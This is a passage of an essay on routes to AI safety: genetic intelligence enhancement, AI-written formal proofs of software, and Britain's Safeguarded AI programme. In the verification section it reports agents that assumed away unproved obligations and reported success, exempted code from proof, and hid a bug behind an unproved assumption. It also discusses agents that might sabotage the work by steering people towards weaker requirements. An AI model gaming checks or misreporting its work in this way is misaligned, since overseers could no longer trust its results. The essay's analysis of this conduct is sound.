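These conditions suit adults, who have a record that others can judge, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the most feasible method of strong enhancement is choosing or changing the genes of future children, who have no such record. Running a copy of a trusted adult's brain would avoid this problem, but in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he rates the danger of altered values as much higher for emulations than for the other methods.

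If one enhanced adult in a hundred chose to work on alignment, a team of 300 would require 30,000 enhanced people, and the other 29,700 would be free to build AI. The institution would also have to judge the character of applicants cleverer than its own staff. MIRI thinks people have a chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones. That is plausible for applicants within today's range of intelligence, but Millidge's clever schemer is the sort of person who would pass the interview.

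### Ethical objections

Deliberately changing the genes that children inherit is illegal in more than 40 countries. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, warns in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* of irreversible harm to health, a new era of eugenics, and more inequality and discrimination. The children might also suffer from technical mistakes, or grow up isolated, with few peers and with parents who struggle to understand them.

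Critics of *New cause area* added that its supporters would not control how others used the technology. One imagined Bulgaria adopting genetic enhancement while Romania banned it, and predicted that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior. Another argued that merely promoting the idea drives away members of groups that have suffered under eugenics. Benson-Tilsen replies that he opposes pressuring anyone to have or not have children. He wants all parents to have cheap, legal access to the technology so that enhanced people do not form a separate class, and he accepts that society still has to work out how to achieve this.

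He also doesn't want the hope of saving humanity to influence parents' decisions, because it could become an excuse for coercion. That rules out raising children to be alignment researchers, so MIRI would have to hope that enough of them chose the work. Millidge asks what would happen if 10% of an enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. A company can shut down or retrain a misaligned AI with few objections, but the equivalents for people are execution, life imprisonment and brainwashing.

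## Measured effort: verifying software by hand and with AI

The proof-based route is easier to judge than human enhancement, because engineers have been proving substantial programs correct for about twenty years. Many have published how long the proofs took, often years. Since late 2025, AI agents have written nearly all the proofs in several large projects, with a small fraction of the earlier effort.

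### The record before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of the system and decides which programs may use which memory and devices. The developers of seL4 wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its code always meets it, which took about 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C code and the complete proof at about 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

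CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into instructions a processor can run. A faulty compiler can put bugs into a correct program, and CompCert's proof rules this out for the stages it covers. The project took about three person-years. Of its 42,000 lines, around 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof.

The effort produced real protection. DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 on an autonomous helicopter in a programme called HACMS and had professional hackers attack it. The hackers started with control of a less important program on board and tried to reach the flight controls from there. They failed because the kernel keeps programs apart, as its developers had proved. Keeping programs apart is an exact requirement that concerns only what happens inside the computer, and nobody proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

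Such proofs stayed rare because they were long and hard to maintain. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. When seL4's developers added one feature, they spent about a person-year updating the proof. Donaldson largely left the field for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many random inputs, because it found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code.

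### An operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) how they verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days with the help of Claude agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system, both of which make proofs much harder.

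Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their results about the exact bytes that the compiler produced, running on the standard mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, whereas many verification projects prove something about the source code and trust the compiler. Their main theorem describes what can appear on the user's screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the only permitted output is "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem also covers several other commands and ways of combining them. It holds however the work of eight cores overlaps, and even after a power cut at any moment.

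The researchers designed the overall plan and the agents wrote the proofs. In a typical instruction, 13 words long, the researchers asked for the proof of one function. The agent would write a proof, run the proof checker Rocq, read the error messages and try again. Up to eight sessions ran at once. The researchers typed 6,058 instructions in all, and the agents produced almost 1.3 million lines of proofs and definitions. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers and the researchers' time.

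Because Rocq checks the proofs, people need to read only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. For the theorem about the screen, that comes to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of the processor model.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, a processor could keep running instructions from an old program after a new one had taken over the same memory. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, software that imitates a processor, and the emulator doesn't keep old instructions as some real processors do.

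The theorem also has gaps. It limits what may appear on the screen but doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, so a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it responds. The theorem also doesn't show that one program can't spy on another's data; seL4's developers have proved this for their kernel. But seL4's proof covers only a single core and leaves out many hardware details that the xv6 proof includes. Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by xv6's 102 days would therefore give a meaningless number.

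Maintenance allows a somewhat better comparison. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions, but most updates were mechanical, because recompiling a program shifts its addresses. The hardest took about 12 hours because the specification changed along with the code. That update is the most similar to the seL4 feature that took a person-year. The xv6 change was smaller, but the reduction in effort is still very large.

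### How much labour AI saves

The fairest test would be to do the same task to the same standard, once by hand and once with AI. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, comes close. The developer had once spent several months proving that one stage of CertiRocq preserves the meaning of programs. In February 2026, the developer asked Claude to prove the same thing about a related stage by the same technique. Claude wrote 7,800 lines in about four days. The developer wrote none of them, but explained the reasoning in ordinary language when Claude got stuck. Having an earlier proof to imitate must have helped, so a proof without a precedent might take longer.

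*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives another comparison, from the German security company secunet. Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote and verified encryption and communication software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. SPARK's tools break verification into small claims called proof obligations, such as that a program never reads past the end of a list. The tools proved all 49,280 obligations for this software.

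One component was FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a comparable version by hand. With the agents, FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision. The work by hand took 40 times as long, or about 20 times as long after adding the time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison "illustrative only", and it does not cover the whole collection. For FrodoKEM and most other modules, the proof shows only that the program will not fail while running, for example by overflowing a number. Only a few parts, such as the widely used AES cipher, are proved to compute the right answer.

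Larger ratios tend to rest on guesses about how long people would have taken. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* claims a speed-up of more than 350 times. The company had AI translate the 1,276 statements of a programming textbook from Rocq into Lean, a newer proof language, and prove each translation equivalent to the original. The models completed 97% of the statements without help. The other 39 depended on six very hard ones, which people solved in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The claimed speed-up relies on the company's untested estimate that the proofs would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand.

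The ratio was much smaller in a project where a person had more to invent. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain contracts. They wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days. The Lean project (2026) estimates that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, so AI cut the time by a factor of about four or five. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight. AI seems to save the most human time when the plan is settled and only the proofs are missing.

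Several experiments have tested proof writing alone. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from Iris, a library of theorems about programs whose parts run at the same time, and had Claude write new ones, with up to 30 retries per theorem. The xv6 proof also relies on Iris. Claude proved all 4,257 theorems, 79% at the first attempt. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in mostly easier collections, including 48% of 118 theorems from CompCert. Claude also proved all 318 theorems in a library where an earlier system had proved barely one in eight.

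Iris's original proofs are public, so Claude may have seen them in training. But the agents had no internet access, and except in trivial cases the new proofs differed from the old ones. Kan and colleagues also had Claude prove 72 statements in Lean that nobody had proved in that language before, though versions of some of these proofs existed in Rocq. Claude succeeded on every one in under two hours.

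Even small models have improved. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to suggest the next step of a proof. Their software tried the suggestions, repaired those that failed and used conventional tools to discard dead ends. It proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4, of which an earlier trained model had proved less than 10%. Progress in mathematics has been similar. According to de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, one mathematician with an AI agent wrote a Lean-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, while an earlier version had taken dozens of people more than a year.

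These results are strong evidence that proving software correct now takes little labour when the requirement is clear. The evidence is less even than the headline ratios suggest, but it comes from different teams, proof languages and kinds of program, and it all supports this conclusion.

### Where agents got stuck

Some attempts have failed. At Basis, the proofs for a JavaScript compiler were still incomplete after 14 days and 93,000 lines.

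A later compiler project got further. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for blockchain contracts. Agents wrote and verified the compiler's second half, which turns an intermediate language called Yul into the blockchain's machine code. They ran for more than 1,700 hours and cost about $150,000 at standard prices. Solidity and JavaScript are very different languages, so this doesn't show that the same agents would have finished the Basis compiler.

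People made some of the most important decisions about Solidus, though no person read or wrote a line of it. The agents spent days trying to prove that a contract and its compiled version would behave alike in every state the rest of the blockchain could be in. A person then suggested proving the stronger claim that the two behave alike whatever the rest of the blockchain does, as long as it responds to both in the same way. This turned out to be easier to prove. Paradigm's staff also had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable, because the agents tended to drift from the original aim when left to decide this themselves. The compiled programs are still nearly three times as long as those from the ordinary compiler.

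Kaashoek and Zeldovich had similar trouble. When their agents reached xv6's file system, the agents described everything in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and the specifications became too long to manage. The researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file and a directory, and the agents could then finish. On other tasks, agents kept adding theorems for days without getting closer to the goal. The researchers usually threw the work away and restated the task more precisely, and three tasks needed three attempts. In one case, two other agents reviewed the first agent's plan about ten times over a few hours. The first agent then finished in two hours a proof it had been stuck on for two days.

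Agents also found ways around the checks. In an early version of one of Philipp's encryption modules, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, but later found that the agent had marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof. A complete ban on exemptions was impossible because code that communicates with the network needs them. An xv6 agent that could not prove a function correct changed the function and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

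This kind of behaviour matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which nobody trusts the AI that writes the proof. If the theorem is fixed in advance, software can provide most of the defence. Kan and colleagues' software rejects a proof if the agent has deleted or weakened the theorem or left out a step, and Rocq can list every assumption behind a finished result. If the theorem has to change during the work, as it did for Solidus, somebody must judge whether each change is legitimate. An agent could then get a weaker guarantee approved while still giving the proof checker a valid proof.

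### Errors beneath valid proofs

The projects also uncovered mistakes in specifications and in components that the proofs took for granted:

| Program | What the proof covered | What was wrong | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp's software for SSH, a system for secure remote login | It never fails while running | It combined two items in the wrong order when making encryption keys | A widely used SSH program could not read the first encrypted message |
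| Philipp's FrodoKEM module | It never fails while running | It encoded messages correctly only at the smallest security setting | It failed published tests for the larger settings |
| xv6's file system, in an early version of the proof | Files survive a power cut | The theorem assumed that every restart began with a brand-new disk | An agent mentioned it when the researchers asked whether the work was finished |
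| The standard RISC-V model behind the xv6 proof | Nothing, because the proof relied on it | One core could restore access to memory that another core had withdrawn | The researchers could not complete the proof |
| A Lean version of zlib, a compression library | Decompressing a compressed file restores the original | The Lean software beneath it could write past the end of its memory | A Claude agent fuzzed it |

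The theorem about xv6's file system was true and machine-checked, but it proved almost nothing about real power cuts, because a real disk keeps its contents. An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, among many irrelevant details, and the researchers had not read that far. Proofs that take little effort to produce come with a lot of text, where important warnings are easy to miss.

The zlib case shows how far down an error can lie. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes how an AI agent rewrote the compression library in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns it unchanged. That would also be true of a program that never compressed anything, but the agent also used the original library's tests to check that the new version behaved like the old one. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test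 of the code. The author removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then told a Claude agent to break it.

After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program uses for basic jobs such as reading files. To read n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A small file can falsely list its size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number the machine can store. Adding 24 exceeds that limit, so the sum wraps around to 23 and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. Data that doesn't fit then spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to use it to take control. The agent also crashed the program's archive-opening code, which nobody had proved anything about.

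When researchers tested CompCert with random programs in 2011, they also found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified stages. In both cases, proof had removed errors from the code it covered, and the remaining errors were elsewhere. An attacker will look in the unverified code first, so a gatekeeper for a powerful AI would need proofs for the layers beneath it too. The xv6 result suggests that this is feasible for software, since its proof extends down to the processor model.

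An encryption program can give correct answers and still reveal its key if the time it takes depends on the key's digits. The proofs did not cover timing, so Philipp measured it separately.

### Requirements that already existed

In nearly all these projects, people knew what correct behaviour was before the agents started. Philipp's agents followed published encryption standards, and xv6 copies the design of Unix, an operating system from the 1970s. Theorem Labs didn't have to write a separate requirement for each statement. A good translation means the same as the original, so software could generate the requirements from that rule. De Moura similarly recommends that engineers write a slow program that is obviously correct and have AI prove that a fast one always gives the same results.

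Theorem Labs had to define "means the same" carefully. In logic, two statements can count as equivalent simply because both are true, so "1 = 1" would be a perfect translation of "my compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. Theorem Labs therefore required the parts of each statement to match as well. The work slowed down where no definition of correct behaviour existed. Paradigm has not yet built the first half of its compiler, partly because nobody had precisely defined what a Solidity program means. The company has written a definition, expects it to contain mistakes, and has set up a public contest to find them.

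Modelling was also a problem, even for a machine that people had designed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of a computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model assumed that a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, but the emulator's disk sometimes changed the order, so the researchers had to revise both the model and part of the proof. Most of the discrepancies were harmless and easy to investigate, because processors and disks have written standards. The objections to guarantees about the physical world still apply, because human bodies and societies have no such standards.

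So agents could probably now verify the gatekeeper code that reads the sensors, checks the proofs and switches to the backup controller. People would still have to supply the world model and decide what counts as harm. None of these experiments tested whether AI can help with that, because in each one, mistakes in the requirements could be found by checking against a standard, an existing program or a machine on a desk. There is no trusted example of an advanced AI acting safely among people to compare a new one with.

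Donaldson and colleagues have begun a project to produce such proofs for the software that runs language models for many customers at once. He chose this software partly because its requirement is unusually precise. For each next word, the output must equal a known mathematical function of the model's weights and the text so far. A proof could show that the software computes this function exactly, and further proofs could show that one customer's data never reaches another. The first proof would be equally valid for a model that was trying to deceive its users.

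## A funded test: Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has paid for a practical test of guaranteed safe AI. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs speculative research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years. The programme aimed to show that a gatekeeper could make the most advanced AI safe enough for critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Less than two years later, ARIA gave up large parts of this plan because general-purpose AI had improved faster than it expected.

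### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple wanted to keep the most powerful models in a secure facility and have them produce narrower AI systems, each with a guarantee for the setting where it would work. An electricity company, for example, would receive a controller and a proof about it, and would never interact with the model that made them. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so cutting that by even 1% would save £70 million a year.

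Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and meant each one to refute a common objection:

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts in power grids or epidemics can write world models and specifications without being mathematicians, and a checker for the proofs |
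| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete with ordinary AI | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has a proved limit on its risk and also outperforms controllers without one |
| Applications | Businesses would use mainstream AI anyway | An organisation that relies on a system with a gatekeeper in its daily operations |

The scaffolding had to let models from different fields work together. For instance, a lockdown changes when people use electricity, so an epidemic model should be able to feed into a model of the power grid.

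For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single British nonprofit, which would train AI to draft world models, search for proofs and produce controllers that were easy to verify. Commercial companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate nonprofit. Dalrymple also wanted tight security, because he thought success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse.

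For the applications, he looked for problems that scientists already understood and could measure, and that were hard mainly because they had "a lot of moving parts". Supply chains and phone networks fit this description much better than human bodies do. Even complete success would therefore have left the strongest objections to world models unanswered.

Under the hoped-for agreement on gatekeepers, developers would use advanced AI only inside guaranteed systems. This would reduce each developer's profit and tempt it to break the agreement. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, developers keep to the agreement if the restricted period is short and the guaranteed systems earn enough in the meantime. He aimed for a period of less than 15 years, with the systems earning more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI could produce.

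### Why ARIA changed course

The nonprofit was due to start work at the beginning of 2026. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams grants to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, due by 1 October 2025, but it never chose a winner. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

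Dalrymple's reason was that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team would add much less. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools such models would use.

This judgement was sound for proof writing. ARIA cites a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications, in which general-purpose models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. The results from 2026 are stronger. The judgement is harder to support for world models, which the nonprofit was also supposed to help scientists write. HASH, a modelling-software company with a leading role in the programme, noted that ARIA had stepped back from this work, and said the question still mattered and that it would keep investing in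 it.

In early 2026, ARIA also changed its plans for applications. Nine teams had received funding for the first phase, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but cancelled the next call, which was meant to turn two to four applications into working products. The original plan allowed that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, which would have made a gatekeeper a much safer way to sell what those models could do. ARIA concluded that this hypothesis had proved false. Customers who can already use a powerful model directly have less reason to wait for one with a guarantee.

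Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director. In the second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with software security. It still planned to work on power grids, medical devices and other physical systems once the tools had matured.

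### The turn to cybersecurity

Software security suits formal verification because attackers working purely through a network can only send bits, and engineers can in principle describe everything a program might do with those bits. Ammann's second reason was that AI had become very good at finding flaws. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she argues that repairing flaws one at a time will not be enough. AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding flaws, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

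Proofs about software would still not prevent most of the harm from cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost. The rest involves methods such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or tampering with a supplier's product.

ARIA opened a £20 million call in May 2026 and later chose eight projects, worth £22 million. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set out a cycle of eight weeks:

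1. For six weeks, a team builds a piece of software and proves that it meets a published specification, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.
2. For one week, independent hackers, who have been able to read all of the team's work, try to break it.
3. In the last week, the team studies the hackers' report and agrees a new target with ARIA, usually a harder one.

One suggested target was the part of an SSH server that faces the internet. Whatever bytes attackers send, they must not be able to crash it or log in without permission. Another was the proof checker itself, because AI agents searching for proofs will also come across any flaw that makes the checker accept a false proof.

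The week of attacks addresses a weakness seen in earlier projects, where a proof was valid but covered the wrong requirement. Hackers aren't bound by the specification, so they can find attacks it doesn't cover. ARIA also judges teams on whether anyone is likely to adopt their software, because a verified server protects people only if it is used.

### Results so far and work still due

The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September 2026, so a team that started on time would have completed only one cycle by early December. It is too early to judge the eight projects, though ARIA has described their aims.

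The theory projects are further along. ARIA funded 22 of them to develop a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is an alternative to today's deep learning, led one. Others went to Abate and Giacobbe, who work on the certificates that serve as danger scores. In April 2026, two more project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. This matters for systems such as a national grid, which are too large to verify in one piece.

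The projects are supposed to lead to a single dissertation-length document that defines the language. Under the June 2025 schedule, programmers were to receive it in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as the intended output, although at least seven of the projects had closed.

Work on pharmaceutical supply chains has come closest to use in industry. HASH's founders interviewed more than 80 people in the business, built a library of mathematical models of how supply chains work, and looked for places where guaranteed AI would be useful. They are now running trials with companies. HASH has also released a database, a query language and an editor for models of processes that run side by side. It had been developing much of this for years, so the programme is only partly responsible for it. HASH still describes proofs of safety as a goal for its platform.

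The programme closes at the end of 2027. The security teams have until the end of November that year, and ARIA is still accepting proposals for more of them. The toolkit is also unfinished. It is meant to be a shared store where many AI agents can work at once, and it should accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Before the extra £18 million, a call listed in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) had offered £14.2 million for the toolkit's software and interfaces. The machine-learning nonprofit was supposed to maintain the code afterwards, but it will not exist, so Ammann has to find another way to do this.

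### Whether AI progress helped or hurt

On a favourable reading, AI progress gave the programme one of its most expensive components for free. In 2024, Dalrymple expected to pay specialists to train AI that could search for proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by October 2026 Claude had, outside the programme, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If proofs are this cheap, a small team can attempt verification projects that nobody would have funded in 2024. ARIA can spend its money on specifications, shared tools and independent attacks, which commercial models alone do not supply.

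On an unfavourable reading, AI progress overtook the plan and reduced it to protecting infrastructure. ARIA no longer funds the controller that was supposed to show that guaranteed AI can compete. The programme now tests whether businesses will adopt verified software, rather than whether they would adopt a gatekeeper. A secure server is harder for a hostile AI to break into, but it doesn't stop the AI from manipulating people or misusing access that its owner has given it. The project on containing AI agents is closer to the original idea, because a proved barrier could limit which files and machines an agent can reach, though it would not check what the agent does inside the barrier.

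Both readings are right about different parts of the plan. AI progress has solved much of the problem of writing proofs. It has also made the hoped-for agreement less likely, because powerful models came into general use before any gatekeeper was ready. It has helped less with world models and specifications, which were already the hardest parts. Ammann herself says getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

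One programme can't settle whether guaranteed safe AI works. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before awarding the main grant, so the cancellation did not follow a failed attempt. It is evidence about the plan's timing, but only weak evidence about whether a provably safe controller can compete. If the security projects succeed, they will show that small teams can verify important software quickly and that it withstands expert attack. That would be valuable, but it would not extend to an AI that gives medical advice. If the projects fail, the cause may be a poor choice of targets or too little time.

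The programme is more informative about planning. Its first thesis appeared in February 2024, and 21 months later its director no longer believed one of the central assumptions. Any similar programme that takes four years to produce a demonstration faces the same risk. ARIA responded quickly, and its short cycles should make the next change of direction less disruptive. But most of the evidence about the change comes from ARIA and the people it funds, who have reason to present the change as an opportunity. The hackers' reports will be better evidence if ARIA publishes them.

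### Relying on models that stay steerable

The programme now depends on commercial AI agents to do most of the work. A proof checker rejects false proofs, but it can't make an agent try hard. An agent could sabotage the project by claiming that a proof was too difficult, or by steering people towards a weaker requirement.

Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they do, people can use them to build stronger safeguards before more dangerous systems arrive. Otherwise, the programme could lose its main source of labour just when the safeguards are most needed. The finished guarantee may not depend on solving alignment, but ARIA's way of producing it relies on ordinary alignment methods continuing to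 work for a few more years.

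## Genetic studies: how far intelligence could be raised, and how soon

People with enhanced intelligence could work on alignment without relying on AI models that may not stay steerable, but someone first has to find a way to enhance them, and most advocates look to genetics. Published studies indicate roughly how many IQ points each genetic method might add. How soon enhanced people could start work depends mainly on how long children take to grow up.

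### Predicting intelligence from DNA

People's DNA differs at millions of places, usually by a single letter. To learn which differences correlate with intelligence, researchers run an association study. They collect DNA samples and cognitive test results from a very large number of people, then examine the places one at a time. Suppose some people have a G where others have an A. Everyone has two copies of that stretch of DNA, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two Gs. If the average test score is 0.1 points higher for each extra G, the researchers record 0.1 as the effect of the G.

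A polygenic score is a prediction that adds up these small effects for one person:

score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of it) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of it) + …

Someone with two copies of a variant that adds 0.1 points per copy and one copy of a variant that adds 0.06 gets 0.26 points from those two places in the genome. Scores for intelligence cover thousands of places or more, because each variant has such a small effect.

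Researchers judge a genetic score by the share of the variance in test results that it explains, which is the square of its correlation with those results. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A genetic score that explains 16% of the variance has a correlation of 0.4 with IQ. People whose genetic score is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, would then have an average IQ of 112. The standard deviation of IQ among them would still be 13.7 points, close to the 15 points in the general population.

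Polygenic scores have improved quickly. The score used in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) was derived from about 235,000 people and explained 4.3% of the variance. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) put the best figure for cognitive abilities at 11%. *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores*, from King's College London, combined a score for cognitive ability with one for years of schooling and explained about 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (Wolfram and colleagues, 2026) reached 16.4% on a reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The highest figure for any cognitive or educational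 outcome is 18%, according to *What do polygenic scores really predict* (Lin, 2026).

The 2026 score probably explains more of the variance in ability than the 16.4% it explains in test results. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and when people take it twice, their two results have a correlation of only 0.61. Some of the variation in results is therefore luck, which DNA can't predict. The standard correction divides the score's correlation with the test, 0.406, by the square root of 0.61, which gives a correlation of 0.52 with the underlying ability, or 27% of the variance.

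The company that sells the score has also not revealed how to calculate it, so nobody else can check the 16.4%. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details. Wolfram and colleagues repeated their analysis with a score built from public data and report that their general conclusions held.

### Siblings and other ancestries

Choosing between embryos requires predicting differences between siblings, which polygenic scores do less well than predicting differences between strangers. Suppose parents with a certain variant tend to read to their children more. Their children often inherit the variant and also hear more stories, so the effect of the stories appears in an association study as an effect of the variant. Two siblings hear the same stories, so the variant no longer helps to predict which of them will do better. A variant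 can also look useful because it is more common in a region with good schools. Lin and colleagues note that cognitive and educational traits show more of these family-level effects than other traits.

It is uncertain how much this reduces accuracy. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, Wolfram and colleagues found that the score's effect within families was 88% of its effect among unrelated people. Lin's group found a larger drop in different data. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites an analysis of UK Biobank that separated the effects of the variants children inherit from the effects associated with the variants their parents carry but don't pass on. For cognitive ability, the two had a correlation of −0.59. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that raise a child's ability tend to lower it when only the parent carries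 them. Hardly anyone believes that. More likely, the studies contain some distortion that geneticists haven't yet identified, and it may affect the scores too.

Accuracy also falls when people's ancestry differs from that of the people in the original study. An association study often picks out a variant that has no effect itself but lies close to one that does, since parents usually pass on neighbouring stretches of DNA together. The two variants may occur together less often in a population with a different history. The 2026 score comes mainly from people of European descent. Among American children, its effect was 89% as large in Hispanic children as in those of European descent, 66% as large in African Americans and 59% as large in East Asians, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. Embryo selection would therefore benefit some families more than others, even if it were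 free.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and implants the embryo with the highest score. The average gain over an embryo chosen at random is

gain = E(n) × spread of the score among siblings

E(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

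The spread among siblings is smaller than the spread in the population. Call the score's variance in the population V. The average of two unrelated parents has a variance of V/2, and this half is the same for all their children. The other V/2 comes from the random half of each parent's DNA that a child happens to get. If a score explains a share r² of the variance in IQ, its predictions therefore have a standard deviation among siblings of 15 × √(r²/2) points. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is

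1.54 × 15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 5 IQ points

At 4%, it is about 3. The same formula gives the rest of this table:

| Embryos | Score explains 4% (about the level of 2019) | 10% | 21% (the 2026 score within families, corrected for test noise) | 50% (all genetic differences between siblings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
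| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 15.8 | 24.3 |

The two best-known estimates fit this arithmetic. Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real people and found that selecting with an existing score would gain an average of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from the five that a typical IVF cycle produces. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos using a future score. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains that Shulman and Bostrom assumed that siblings differ by a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that a clinic could measure all of this difference.

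Karavani's group calculated that quadrupling the variance explained by the score would double the gain to about 6 points. It took less than seven years to reach the 2026 score, which explains nearly four times as much variance. Shai Carmi, one of the paper's senior authors, had thought that larger gains might be possible in 20 years or so, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

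*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* takes 14% as the most that any score of the usual kind could explain within families, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to 6 points. The 14% limit is based on ordinary, noisy test results, so it doesn't contradict the 21% in the table. But it does suggest that the 2026 score already captures most of what such scores can.

Other variation can easily outweigh the gain for a single child. Karavani's group considered a favourable case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that predicted IQ better than the one they had. The chosen child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95% range was 88 to 125, and the child had about a one in four chance of being below average. The group also studied height, which scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only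 a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

IVF also reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second best may fail to implant. Branwen, an independent writer, modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* with data from two groups of patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing from ten embryos should have added about 3 points, but the average gain in the model was only 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. The losses would matter less for young women who produce many eggs.

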